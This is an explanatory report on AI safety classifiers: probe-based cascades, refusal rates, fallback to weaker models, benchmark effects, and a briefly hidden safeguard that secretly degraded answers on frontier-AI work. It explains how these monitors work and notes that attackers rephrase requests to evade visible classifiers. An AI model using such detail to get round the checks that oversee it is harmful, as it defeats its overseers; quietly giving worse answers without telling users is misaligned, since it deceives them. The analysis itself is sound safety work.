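Running the probe takes very little computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' worked example, the main model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, and the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

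A probe that acted on each token by itself would be jumpy, since one odd word could stop a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore average the logits over the latest M tokens:

sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

The window for averaging logits is M = 16 tokens, which worked better than much shorter or longer windows. Suppose that 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8. Alone, the unusual token would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. Averaged with its neighbours, it gives a logit of −3.25 and a probability of about 4%. In deployment, the system instead uses an exponential moving average, which blends each new logit into a running score. This has a similar effect and requires storing only one number between tokens.

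### The probe's training loss

The probe has the same problem as the 2025 answer classifier, because its labels describe complete exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph but only one turns to weapons, and every token counts equally, training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout that paragraph. A filter with a low threshold might then block the paragraph.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe's smoothed logit is highest:

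L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(sₜ))

wₜ = exp(sₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ/τ)

The sum in the second formula runs over all the positions u in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the highest logits. If a harmful exchange has three positions with smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight, so the probe can score the first two as harmless with almost no penalty. Scoring the whole exchange as harmless still incurs a penalty, mostly at the position with the highest logit.

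For a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes false alarms, because one confident prediction of harm receives nearly all the weight, however many correct predictions surround it. This suits a filter, since a single flag is enough to spoil an answer. In tests, combining smoothing and weighting did better than using either alone, and better than the highest-score-so-far approach from 2025.

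Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their exchanges and found that adding more didn't help. A classifier based on the larger Claude Sonnet 4 labeled each exchange with a probability, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

### Combining the two verdicts

The probe alone was nearly as good at catching attacks as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. This is a reason to let it choose which exchanges deserve a closer look and not to let it block them by itself. When the probe's score passes the first-stage threshold, the external classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines their logits:

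z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 2, or an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier gives −3, or about 5%. The combined logit is −0.25, or 44%. If the final threshold were 50%, a figure invented for this example, the user would receive the answer because the classifier's low score outweighed the probe's high one.

Averaging helps because the probe and the external classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their rankings of the same attacks agreed less than those of two external classifiers. When the researchers compared different pairings, they chose the weights that did best on the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. Equal weights were close to the best choice for the probe and the external classifier, so the exact values probably don't matter much.

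On real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the external classifier in the second stage, and the final decision flagged 0.05%, or 50 in every 100,000, to be blocked. In the units used earlier, if the probe adds practically nothing, checking 100 exchanges takes 5.5 times three units, or 16.5, compared with 130 for the cascade without a probe. This accounts for the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

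### Compute and refusal rates compared

Cunningham and colleagues give the compute for each system relative to their own reimplementation of the older design, which they set at 100.

| System | What reads every exchange | Relative compute | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One Haiku-sized classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
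| Two-stage cascade | A classifier a third the size of the second stage | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade system | A linear probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

People whom Anthropic paid to attack these systems also found serious weaknesses less often in the newer ones.

The production-grade system refuses 14 more queries per 100,000 than the cascade without a probe. The difference may not come from the design, because the systems guarded different Claude models at different times. According to the main text, the production-grade system's figure comes from a month of shadow deployment in December 2025, but an appendix describes the rates as coming from the first week after deployment.

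The older design's 0.073% is much lower than the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for supposedly the same approach. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the difference, but different thresholds are probably the main reason. Sharma and colleagues allowed an increase of 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and a rate of 5% on single queries. The reimplementation's limit was 0.1% on WildChat.

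The units also differ, since the 0.38 points refer to conversations and the 0.073% to queries, and a long conversation gives a filter several opportunities to intervene. Chance could also have played a part, because 0.38% of Sharma and colleagues' 5,000 conversations is only 19. However, the reimplementation covered all four types of weapons, not just chemical ones, and broader rules normally lead to more refusals, so its rate should have been higher, not lower.

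Anthropic compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38% and calls this an 87% drop. The drop from the reimplementation's 0.073% is about a third, which is probably a fairer estimate of what the new design achieved. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues count every refused query. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the system may mistakenly block less than 0.05% of traffic.

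The 3.5% compute figure is a share of the old overhead, not of the total cost of running the model. If the old overhead was 23.7%, then 3.5% of it is about 0.8%, close to the "roughly 1%" that Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Anthropic doesn't show its calculation, and this one is approximate because the reimplementation used a smaller answer classifier than the 2025 system. The same second-stage classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheap model than to that of an expensive one like Opus.

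### OpenAI's topic classifier

OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first tier checks the topic of the content, while Anthropic's checks for signs of harm or an attempted attack. In the system for GPT-5, according to a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, "a fast, topical classifier model" determines whether content is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning monitor, which takes more compute to run, works through the case and then judges whether the content is dangerous.

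Recognising a topic is easier than recognising a dangerous request, so OpenAI's topic classifier may be less likely to miss something. But it also sends students' homework and ordinary medical questions to the second tier, and on a service for biologists it would send nearly everything. The cost of OpenAI's design therefore depends on how much people talk about biology, while the cost of Anthropic's depends on how many exchanges look suspicious.

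The second tier keeps such a broad first tier from becoming a nuisance. Fable 5's broad launch filter gives an idea of what users would experience if a topic classifier made the final decision. With a second tier, a biology student should notice at most a delay, if the monitor judges the question correctly.

### Should the classifier reason before it decides?

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that letting a safety classifier reason can make it much worse at the strict thresholds that filters need, even though reasoning helps language models with many other tasks. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to judge whether text was safe, then tested it with and without written reasoning. In both cases, the score was the probability the model assigned to the word "Unsafe".

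With reasoning and the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier caught 77% of unsafe text but also flagged 15% of safe text, which is too much for a chatbot to block. Raising the threshold until at most 1% of safe text was flagged reduced the share of unsafe text caught to 13.8%. Without reasoning, the classifier caught 40.0% at the same false positive rate.

Reasoning makes the classifier overconfident, so its scores cluster near 0 and 1 even when it is wrong. In one example, a model initially gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe, and this rose to 99% as its reasoning moved toward the wrong answer. No threshold can separate a harmless message from a dangerous one if both score 0.99. Without reasoning, the mistakes tended to have more moderate scores, so raising the threshold removed many of them.

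Models built for reasoning had the same difficulty. QwQ-32B caught 16.8% of unsafe text with its reasoning on and 30.6% with it off, again at a 1% false positive rate. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked worse in both modes and caught nothing on several datasets. Models tend to repeat a few numbers, so too many texts get the same score to set a precise threshold. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was very certain improved results with reasoning on, but they were still worse overall than with reasoning off.

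Reasoning sometimes improved detection. Chegini and colleagues also tested whether models could spot answers that a source document didn't support. On one set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B's recall was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without, and averaging the model's scores from the two runs raised recall to 79.2%. They tried averaging only on this kind of task, so it is less clear how much it would help a safety filter, which would also need both runs.

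Martin and Roger's May 2026 comparison seems at first to contradict these results. They tested Qwen3 models as one-token classifiers, which answer 1 or 0 immediately, and as thinking classifiers, which reason before giving a score from 0 to 100. The thinking classifiers did better, and combining several attempts improved them further.

The two papers use different measures. Martin and Roger's main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It averages over all thresholds, including many that would block far too much for a real product. Chegini and colleagues also found that reasoning generally improved overall performance, and that the disadvantage appeared when false positives had to be rare. For a filter that interrupts users, performance at a low false-positive rate is more relevant. But the Llama result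 comes from a small model, and a stronger reasoning monitor might not become overconfident in the same way.

The 1% false positive rate is about right for the second stage of a cascade, though it is well above a production refusal rate of 0.05%. In Anthropic's system, roughly 0.9% of escalated exchanges end in a block. A reasoning monitor used as the second stage would need a similarly strict threshold, and the harmless exchanges it checked would be ones the first stage had already flagged.

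Reasoning also takes a lot of compute. When Sharma and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason as both a prompt classifier and an answer classifier, the two together wrote an average of 483 tokens per exchange, while the answers they were checking averaged 607. That much extra computation would be hard to justify for all traffic, but a cascade could use reasoning on only the small share that looks suspicious, as OpenAI's does.

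A developer can also use reasoning to label the training data but leave reasoning out of the deployed filter. Martin and Roger had a model label examples by thinking about them, trained it to reproduce those labels in one token, and repeated the process five times. The resulting model performed nearly as well as one trained on the correct labels. One-token training also improved the model when it was later allowed to think, raising the AUC from 0.84 to 0.94 in one experiment. If this works for production filters, a developer could run the reasoning only during training and deploy a classifier that answers immediately.

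## What happens to the answer when the classifier fires?

The developer chooses what the user receives after a flag, and this choice can matter as much as the classifier. For the launch announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic tested the cybersecurity filter in a mode that blocked flagged responses, and the model made no progress on the hacking tasks. In the apps, the filter sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so a user could still get whatever help Opus 4.8 would give.

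### Blocked and interrupted answers

In the simplest case, the classifier blocks the request before the model has written anything. Fable 5's API has done this by default since launch. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the program that sent the request receives an empty answer with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category and a short explanation. The five categories are cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. The category is blank if the refusal doesn't fit any of them.

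When the classifier blocks an answer, the API still returns status 200, the standard HTTP code for success, so a program that only checks for errors, such as a carelessly written benchmark script, won't detect the block.

If the classifier fires partway through an answer, the program receives only a fragment, and the stream ends with the same stop reason. Anthropic tells developers to discard the fragment. They also have to remove or rephrase the message that caused the block, or clear the conversation. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, later requests in that conversation will also be refused.

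Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about refusals by the model itself. The streaming guide lists them as ordinary text, with no special stop reason. However, Anthropic says in a billing guide for Fable 5 that they produce the same "refusal" stop reason as a classifier block, and that the category shows which classifier fired. Anyone counting model refusals and classifier blocks separately should check both the stop reason and the text.

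Users may also have to pay for a blocked answer. In June, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* said that the company didn't charge for a refusal that arrived before any output. By September, it was charging for these refusals in three categories: biology, competing AI models and reasoning extraction. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Users whose harmless questions are blocked by mistake in these categories are charged too, though Anthropic says it measures few such false positives.

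### Switching to a weaker model

When a classifier fires in Fable 5's apps, the app reruns the request on Opus 4.8, displays a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users can turn off this automatic switch. A flag then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model by hand. The classifiers also check files, search results and the app's stored memory, so something the user never typed can cause a flag.

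API developers have to request fallback. They can list up to three models for the system to try in order or, in the current version, let Anthropic choose one based on the category of the refusal. The response identifies the model that produced the final answer and marks where one model took over from another.

When the classifier fires, streaming can change the text of the answer, though it normally affects only how the text arrives. With streaming, the weaker fallback model continues from the text that Fable 5 has already written, so the user gets one answer written by two models. Without streaming, the API drops the partial answer and the fallback model starts again.

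In either case, the fallback model doesn't receive Fable 5's hidden reasoning. The API passes on only the visible part of an interrupted answer, and it removes Fable 5's reasoning from earlier turns because Opus 4.8 can't read it. Suppose Fable 5 has used several thousand tokens to plan how to move a company's database and has written the first two steps when a classifier fires. Opus 4.8 would receive those two steps but not the plan, so it might choose a third step that doesn't fit them.

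Fallback can also fail. If the weaker model is overloaded, or the developer has used up its allowance for that model, the API returns the original refusal. The same test might therefore produce more blocks at a busy time than at a quiet one.

### Fallback for the rest of a task

A single flag during a long task can leave all the remaining work to the weaker model. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that an agent performs by typing commands. In 20.9% of trials, the filter fired and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. In the apps, the conversation also stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the original message may then trigger the filter again.

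For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered, a feature called sticky routing. This avoids paying for repeated attempts that the filter would probably block. But an agent that triggered the filter while reading a security log could then do an hour of unrelated work on the weaker model.

These later turns are easy to misread because the API marks a switch only when a model has just declined, so a program has to check the model name on every response. Anthropic doesn't guarantee sticky routing, so a request may go back to Fable 5 at any point. Any agent that the main agent delegates work to needs its own fallback setting, or the filter may block that agent while the main one continues with Opus.

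Some of Anthropic's interfaces switched models automatically, with no option to turn this off. The system card doesn't name these interfaces, and the only sign of a switch it mentions for them is a session event, which is an entry in the session's record that software can read. Someone who saw only the finished work might not know that two models had produced it.

After a refusal in Managed Agents, an Anthropic product for running agents, the turn currently ends and the session goes idle. Anthropic says a program should check two fields for a refusal, because the stop reason may look the same as for a normally completed turn and the details field may be blank.

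### The hidden safeguard against frontier AI development

Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that made the model less useful without notifying the user, rather than blocking answers or switching models. The launch announcement covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised that users would know whenever a request fell back to Opus 4.8, but it didn't mention this safeguard.

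The fourth area, work on frontier language models, appeared on page 13 of the system card. It included building the systems that train such models and designing the chips they run on. Willison (2026) preserved the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. The safeguard would "limit effectiveness" through methods such as these three:

- Prompt modification changes the request before the model reads it.
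- Steering vectors are lists of numbers that the system adds to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones that a system can switch on for particular requests.

Anthropic worried about speeding up AI development in general, and especially about helping other companies build models as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic chose to enforce the ban automatically because a ban alone does little to stop people who are willing to break it. The company said it was uncertain how severe the risk was, and it expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of requests.

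Another argument for secrecy was security. An attacker who can see the switch knows that a request has triggered the classifier and can keep rephrasing it until the switch no longer happens. A hidden safeguard gives no such feedback, so the developer can aim it at a narrower set of requests.

Critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. Understanding AI reports that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the plan "shockingly hostile". AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" and wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Others worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research.

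The benchmarking objection is strong. Suppose a university group asks Fable 5 to speed up a training program and it suggests a poor method. The group might conclude that the model is bad at this kind of engineering, when the safeguard had made its answer worse. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the safeguard could affect every attempt.

The secrecy also affected far more people than the safeguard did. Even with a low trigger rate, anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic had degraded it, and had no way to check.

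Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch. Requests that triggered this safeguard would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would know when this happened. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the original plan a serious mistake that Anthropic had fixed within 48 hours.

Anthropic admitted that making the safeguard visible would bring more false positives. Attackers can test a visible classifier, so it needs a wider margin around the requests it is meant to catch. The change was probably still worth it, because a researcher whose request the new filter flags by mistake gets a labelled answer from a capable older model and can decide whether to rely on it.

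### Changing the reasoning itself

The hidden safeguard differed from an ordinary filter because it changed how the model worked on the problem. An ordinary filter leaves the model's hidden reasoning unchanged until it intervenes. A developer can switch the filter off, or let it run without acting, and see the answer it would have blocked.

If a developer changes the prompt, the activations or the weights, the model may reason differently from that point on. There is then no unaltered answer to recover. To find out how much the safeguard lowered performance, the developer has to run the task again without it and compare the results. Outsiders couldn't do this with Fable 5, because they had no version without the safeguard.

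Anthropic found that early prototypes of this safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5. The failures resembled "answer thrashing", a problem Anthropic had documented in the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. The system card discusses them under model welfare because they came with apparent distress, which Anthropic tracked through the model's behaviour and probes of its activations.

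The version of the safeguard that Anthropic launched didn't increase apparent distress compared with the model without safeguards. It may still have impaired the model's reasoning, because it was meant to make the model less effective and a model can reason badly without showing distress. Anthropic's account gives no failure rates for the prototypes or the launched version, so it is hard to judge how much damage they did.

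These methods also complicate the claim that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Prompt modification and steering don't change the stored weights, but fine-tuning would change the weights used for the affected requests. Anthropic gave the methods as examples and didn't say which ones the launched version used. Steering could also make an activation probe less accurate if the probe was fitted to the model's normal activations.

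### What the latest models do

Anthropic's documentation describes only visible outcomes for its newer models. Fable 5.1 sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar rules for Opus 5.5, which also sends requests about frontier model development to Opus 5.

Attempts to extract hidden reasoning are an exception. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block them outright, whereas Fable 5 sent distillation requests to Opus 4.8 at launch. A harmless prompt can trigger this block if it includes an instruction to fill in a "reasoning" section before answering, as many older prompts do. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and advises developers to change the prompt instead.

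OpenAI used fallback before Fable 5 existed. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it sent requests that looked like high-risk hacking to the older GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, at first only an early test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice, and its other products were to get one a few days later. API request logs did show which model had answered. Some users could therefore have briefly received the weaker model's answers without an on-screen notice.

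OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 may pause a response while it runs an extra safety check, then either continue or display the message "This content can't be shown". Users who don't want to wait can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and weaker model, but OpenAI says it won't switch models without telling them. If an account sends many requests that look risky, the extra checks may temporarily apply to all its requests, including those on unrelated subjects.

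OpenAI can also temporarily cut off API access for one end user or a whole organisation after too much suspicious traffic. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, and its *Safety overview* (2026) gives the current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, the Critical rating. For organisations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, the system can also reject individual requests, sometimes in the middle of a stream.

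Astra has further checks on what it does as an agent. Notebookcheck reported before Astra's release that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would ask the user to review a flagged action before continuing, while a task running through the API would stop. Asking the user makes sense if the model may have gone beyond its instructions, but it offers little protection if the user is the attacker.

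### Weighing the options

No outcome is best for every purpose. The table compares the main ones, assuming that the classifier has fired correctly.

| Outcome | Protection against misuse | What the user knows | Effect on the work | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block before any text | Strong | That a filter fired, and often why | Stops | Good while the filter stays the same |
| Answer cut off midway | Weaker, because some text has arrived | That the answer is incomplete | Stops, leaving a fragment | Weaker, because the cut may move between runs |
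| Visible fallback for one request | Depends on the weaker model and its own filters | Which model answered | Continues | Good if someone records the model |
| Fallback for the rest of a task | Depends on the weaker model and its own filters | May miss the switch if nobody is watching | Continues with less ability | Weaker, because the switch may come at a different turn |
| Hidden reduction in quality | Depends on how much useful help remains | Nothing | Continues, perhaps with unexplained mistakes | Poor for anyone outside the company |

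Fallback is usually the most convenient choice for ordinary users. A programmer whose harmless request triggers a filter would probably prefer an answer from Opus 4.8 to an error message. Fallback is also reasonably safe if the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help the filter is meant to prevent. Opus 4.8 has its own filters and may block the request too.

When an agent runs unattended, stopping is sometimes better than continuing with a weaker model. A block might leave half the files in a project changed, but someone will notice that the work has stopped. If a weaker model finishes the job and makes a subtle mistake, it may take longer to find. A company that has tested only Fable 5 on its code might reasonably prefer the agent to stop.

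Researchers who need repeatable results have the most reason to name a specific fallback model, because Anthropic doesn't publish its default fallback choices for each model and may change them. Results can also depend on the cloud provider. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, records which model produced each response. But according to the institute's *Fallbacks*, Inspect's automatic fallback works only through Anthropic's own API, and Inspect ignores the setting on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. The same test could therefore return an answer from Opus 4.8 through one provider and an empty response through another.

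## How does a filter change a benchmark score?

Four numbers determine how much a filter changes a benchmark score. They refer to items, and an item can be a single question or, for an agent, one attempt at a long task:

- f is the share of items that the filter flags.
- u is the main model's accuracy on the unflagged items.
- m is the accuracy the main model would have on the flagged items with the filter off.
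- b is the accuracy of the fallback answers on the flagged items.

### Four scores for the same model

If a filter flags a fraction f of a benchmark's items, the score depends on how those items are handled. With the filter off, the main model answers everything. It gets a fraction u of the unflagged items right and a fraction m of the flagged ones, so the unfiltered score is (1 − f)u + fm. With fallback, a weaker model answers the flagged items and gets a fraction b of them right, so the blended score is (1 − f)u + fb. If flagged items get no credit, the zero-credit score is (1 − f)u. The answered-only score also leaves the flagged items out of the total, so it is (1 − f)u divided by 1 − f, which equals u.

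Suppose a filter flags 10% of the questions on a chemistry test. The main model gets 80% of the unflagged questions right and would get 70% of the flagged ones right. The fallback model gets 40% of the flagged ones right.

| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | (1 − f)u + fm | 79% |
| Blended | (1 − f)u + fb | 76% |
| Zero-credit | (1 − f)u | 72% |
| Answered-only | u | 80% |

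Fallback lowers the unfiltered score by f(m − b), or 3 points here, while blocking lowers it by fm, or 7 points, if blocked items get zero credit. Blocking therefore lowers scores most on the subjects the main model is best at. Fallback has little effect if the weaker model is nearly as good on the flagged items, even if there are many.

ProgramBench is close to the extreme case of f = 1. The agent must rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation, a kind of task that Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers block. Anthropic reports scores of 84–93% for Mythos 5 and 79–88% for Opus 4.8, depending on the number of episodes, and none for Fable 5. If the filter flagged every task at the start, falling back to Opus 4.8 would lower the score by about 5 points, and blocking would lower it to zero. There would be no answered-only score, because Fable 5 wouldn't have answered any tasks.

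### What an outside tester can calculate

A tester without access to the unfiltered model can measure f, u and b, but not m. The tester still knows that the unfiltered score lies between the zero-credit score and that score plus f. It is at the low end if the main model would have failed every flagged item, and at the high end if the model would have solved them all.

Vals AI, which independently tests AI models, published enough detail to work this out for Fable 5.1. It ran the model with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, then recalculated the scores with every fallback-assisted task counted as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports fallback on 23 of 267 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks. It reports fallback on 195 of 262 tasks in SRE Bench, named after site reliability engineering (keeping online services running). The other figures in the table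 follow from these counts and the two published scores.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share of tasks (f) | 8.6% | 74.4% |
| Blended score | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Zero-credit score | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Answered-only score (u) | 86.5% | 41.8% |
| Accuracy on fallback-assisted tasks (b) | 69.6% | 16.4% |
| Possible range of the unfiltered score | 79.0–87.6% | 10.7–85.1% |

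The Terminal-Bench range is narrow enough to be useful. If the main model would have done at least as well as the fallback on the flagged tasks, the range narrows to between 85.0% and 87.6%. The SRE Bench results are almost no help in judging how good the unfiltered model is, and a reader could get three quite different impressions of Fable 5.1 from the same run.

### The Terminal-Bench 2.1 example

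On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5 (unfiltered), 84.3% for the original Fable 5 (filtered) and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 (the fallback model). All three used the same reasoning effort and the same harness, which is the software that passes the model's commands to the terminal. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 each made five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, for 445 trials. Fable 5 presumably did too, since the filter switched 20.9% of its trials to Opus 4.8, which matches 93 of 445.

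If the filter had picked those trials at random, Mythos 5 would score about 88.0% on them and Opus 4.8 about 82.7%, ignoring any effect of switching partway through. The expected loss is then:

f(m − b) = 0.209 × (88.0 − 82.7) ≈ 1.1 points

The actual loss was 3.7 points, more than three times the loss expected from random flagging. Dividing 3.7 by 0.209 gives an implied gap of 17.7 points between Mythos 5 and the fallback system on the flagged trials. Fable 5 succeeded in about 16 fewer trials than Mythos 5, whereas random flagging would have reduced its successes by about five.

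This calculation only works with scores from the same harness. When Terminal-Bench (2026) ran Opus 4.8 for its public leaderboard, the model scored 78.9% in Claude Code and 74.6% in another harness, Terminus 2. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports 71.9% for the same model in Terminus 2. Combining that 71.9% with Anthropic's 88.0% for Mythos 5 would raise the expected loss to 3.4 points. The puzzle would only appear to be solved, because most of the increase would come from the change in test conditions rather than the filter.

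The loss may be larger because the flagged tasks favoured the stronger model or because the handover hurt performance, or the difference may be noise.

### Did the flagged tasks favour the stronger model?

A filter flags tasks by subject, not at random. Fable 5's classifiers detect cybersecurity content, among other subjects, and Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits. If the flagged Terminal-Bench tasks needed similar skills, replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 would lower the score more on those tasks than on an average task.

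If Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by 17.7 points on the flagged trials and about 2 points on the others, that would account for all three published scores without the handover itself lowering performance. Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points overall. If 3.7 of those points came from the flagged fifth of the trials, the other 1.6 came from the remaining four-fifths, which works out to a lead of about 2 points there.

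This advantage would be very uneven, though. ProgramBench also falls within the cybersecurity filter's scope, and Mythos 5 led by only about 5 points there. Terminal-Bench scores are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for such a large gap. Even if Mythos 5 had solved every flagged trial, the gap would require the fallback system to have solved no more than 82.3% of them. Task-by-task results for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 would show whether the advantage was concentrated there, but Anthropic's system card gives only the totals.

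### Did the handover hurt performance?

Opus 4.8 might do worse when it takes over a task halfway through than when it does the whole task itself. It has to continue a plan it didn't make, and Fable 5's hidden reasoning isn't there to explain it. The implied gap can be split to allow for this. If o is the accuracy Opus 4.8 would have had on the flagged tasks working alone, then:

m − b = (m − o) + (o − b)

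m − o is the stronger model's advantage on those tasks, and o − b is the loss from the handover. If o − b is negative, the weaker model benefited from the work it inherited.

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) found that it usually does benefit. The experiments used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with mini-SWE-agent, the harness Anthropic also used for Terminal-Bench. In one direction, a stronger model began each task and a weaker one took over after a set number of steps. The paper tested seven switching points, from the step by which 5% of the stronger model's own runs had finished to the step by which half had, calculated separately for easy, medium and hard tasks. It compared the models only on tasks that had reached the switch.

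| | Weaker model alone | Switch from stronger to weaker | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 65.6% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 63.6% | 81.0% | 85.8% |

In both pairs, the weaker model did better after a handover than alone. By Ganz and colleagues' measure, the Claude pair kept half of the stronger model's advantage and the GPT pair kept 79%. If something similar happened on Terminal-Bench, random flagging should have lowered Fable 5's score by less than 1.1 points, perhaps by 0.2 to 0.6.

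That makes the observed loss harder to explain. If the handover preserved half of the stronger model's advantage, as with the Claude pair, Mythos 5 alone would have to beat Opus 4.8 alone by about 35 points on the flagged tasks to leave a gap of 17.7 points. Those tasks would then contribute 7.4 points to the overall difference between the two models, but that difference was only 5.3 points. Opus 4.8 would therefore have to be better than Mythos 5 on the other tasks combined, which seems unlikely. So either the handover helped less on Terminal-Bench, or part of the 3.7-point loss is noise.

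The handover may have been less helpful than in the experiment. In the experiment's main condition, the weaker model received the stronger one's full history, including its reasoning. When Ganz and colleagues removed this history and left only the edited files, the Claude pair kept 28% of the advantage and the GPT pair 53%. Anthropic's API falls in between, because the fallback model receives the visible work but not the reasoning. The researchers also fixed the switching points in advance, whereas a filter switches when something looks dangerous, which may well be the hardest part of the task.

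Time limits could also affect the score. In Vals AI's runs with Terminus 2, Opus 4.8 took an average of 15 minutes 30 seconds per Terminal-Bench test and Fable 5 took 8 minutes 25 seconds. If the filter fires after Fable 5 has worked for several minutes, the slower Opus 4.8 has to finish in the remaining time. Fable 5's work might save Opus 4.8 more time than it took, but Fable 5 might also have chosen an approach that Opus 4.8 has to abandon.

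Switching models during a task can raise a score. In SWE-bench (2025), an agent that alternated between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 throughout each task solved 333 of 500 problems, more than either model solved alone. Combinations with Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no particular improvement. Alternating gives each model a chance to correct the other's mistakes, whereas a safety fallback usually switches once and the weaker model finishes the task.

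A better test would measure the handover directly. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) have one model write the early turns of a conversation and another write the last, then compare each result with the same conversation without a switch. For Fable 5, this would mean running Opus 4.8 alone on the tasks from the 93 flagged trials and taking the difference between its score and the score on those trials.

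### Could the difference be noise?

A model that attempts the same tasks twice will rarely get exactly the same score. If all 445 trials for each configuration are independent, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.880 × 0.120 / 445 + 0.843 × 0.157 / 445) ≈ 0.023

The standard error is 2.3 points, so the 3.7-point loss is about 1.6 standard errors from zero. If the filter had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still appear about 11% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 8.2. Dividing both ends by 0.209 gives a range of −4 to 39 points around the implied gap of 17.7. The random-flagging estimate of 1.1 points is well within the interval for the loss.

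But the trials aren't independent, because they consist of five attempts at each of 89 tasks. If a model either always solves a given task or never does, repeating the task adds no information about how the model would do on other tasks. The effective sample size would then be 89, and the standard error of the difference would be √5 times as large, or about 5.2 points. *evalci* (2026), citing earlier work by Miller, reports that standard errors that account for repeated attempts can be more than three times the usual ones. With five attempts per task, they can be at most about 2.2 times as large.

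Using the same 89 tasks for both configurations also makes the gap easier to measure, because a task that is hard for both lowers both scores and changes the gap little. Suppose that task difficulty accounts for 60% of the variance (an invented figure) and affects both configurations equally. Comparing them task by task removes this part, and the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. The 3.7-point loss would then be 2.5 standard errors from zero, making it much harder to attribute to chance.

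This kind of comparison is called paired analysis. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explained its advantages for language models, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in controlled experiments it can detect differences several times smaller. Paired analysis requires the result for each task, so nobody can do it with the totals in Anthropic's system card.

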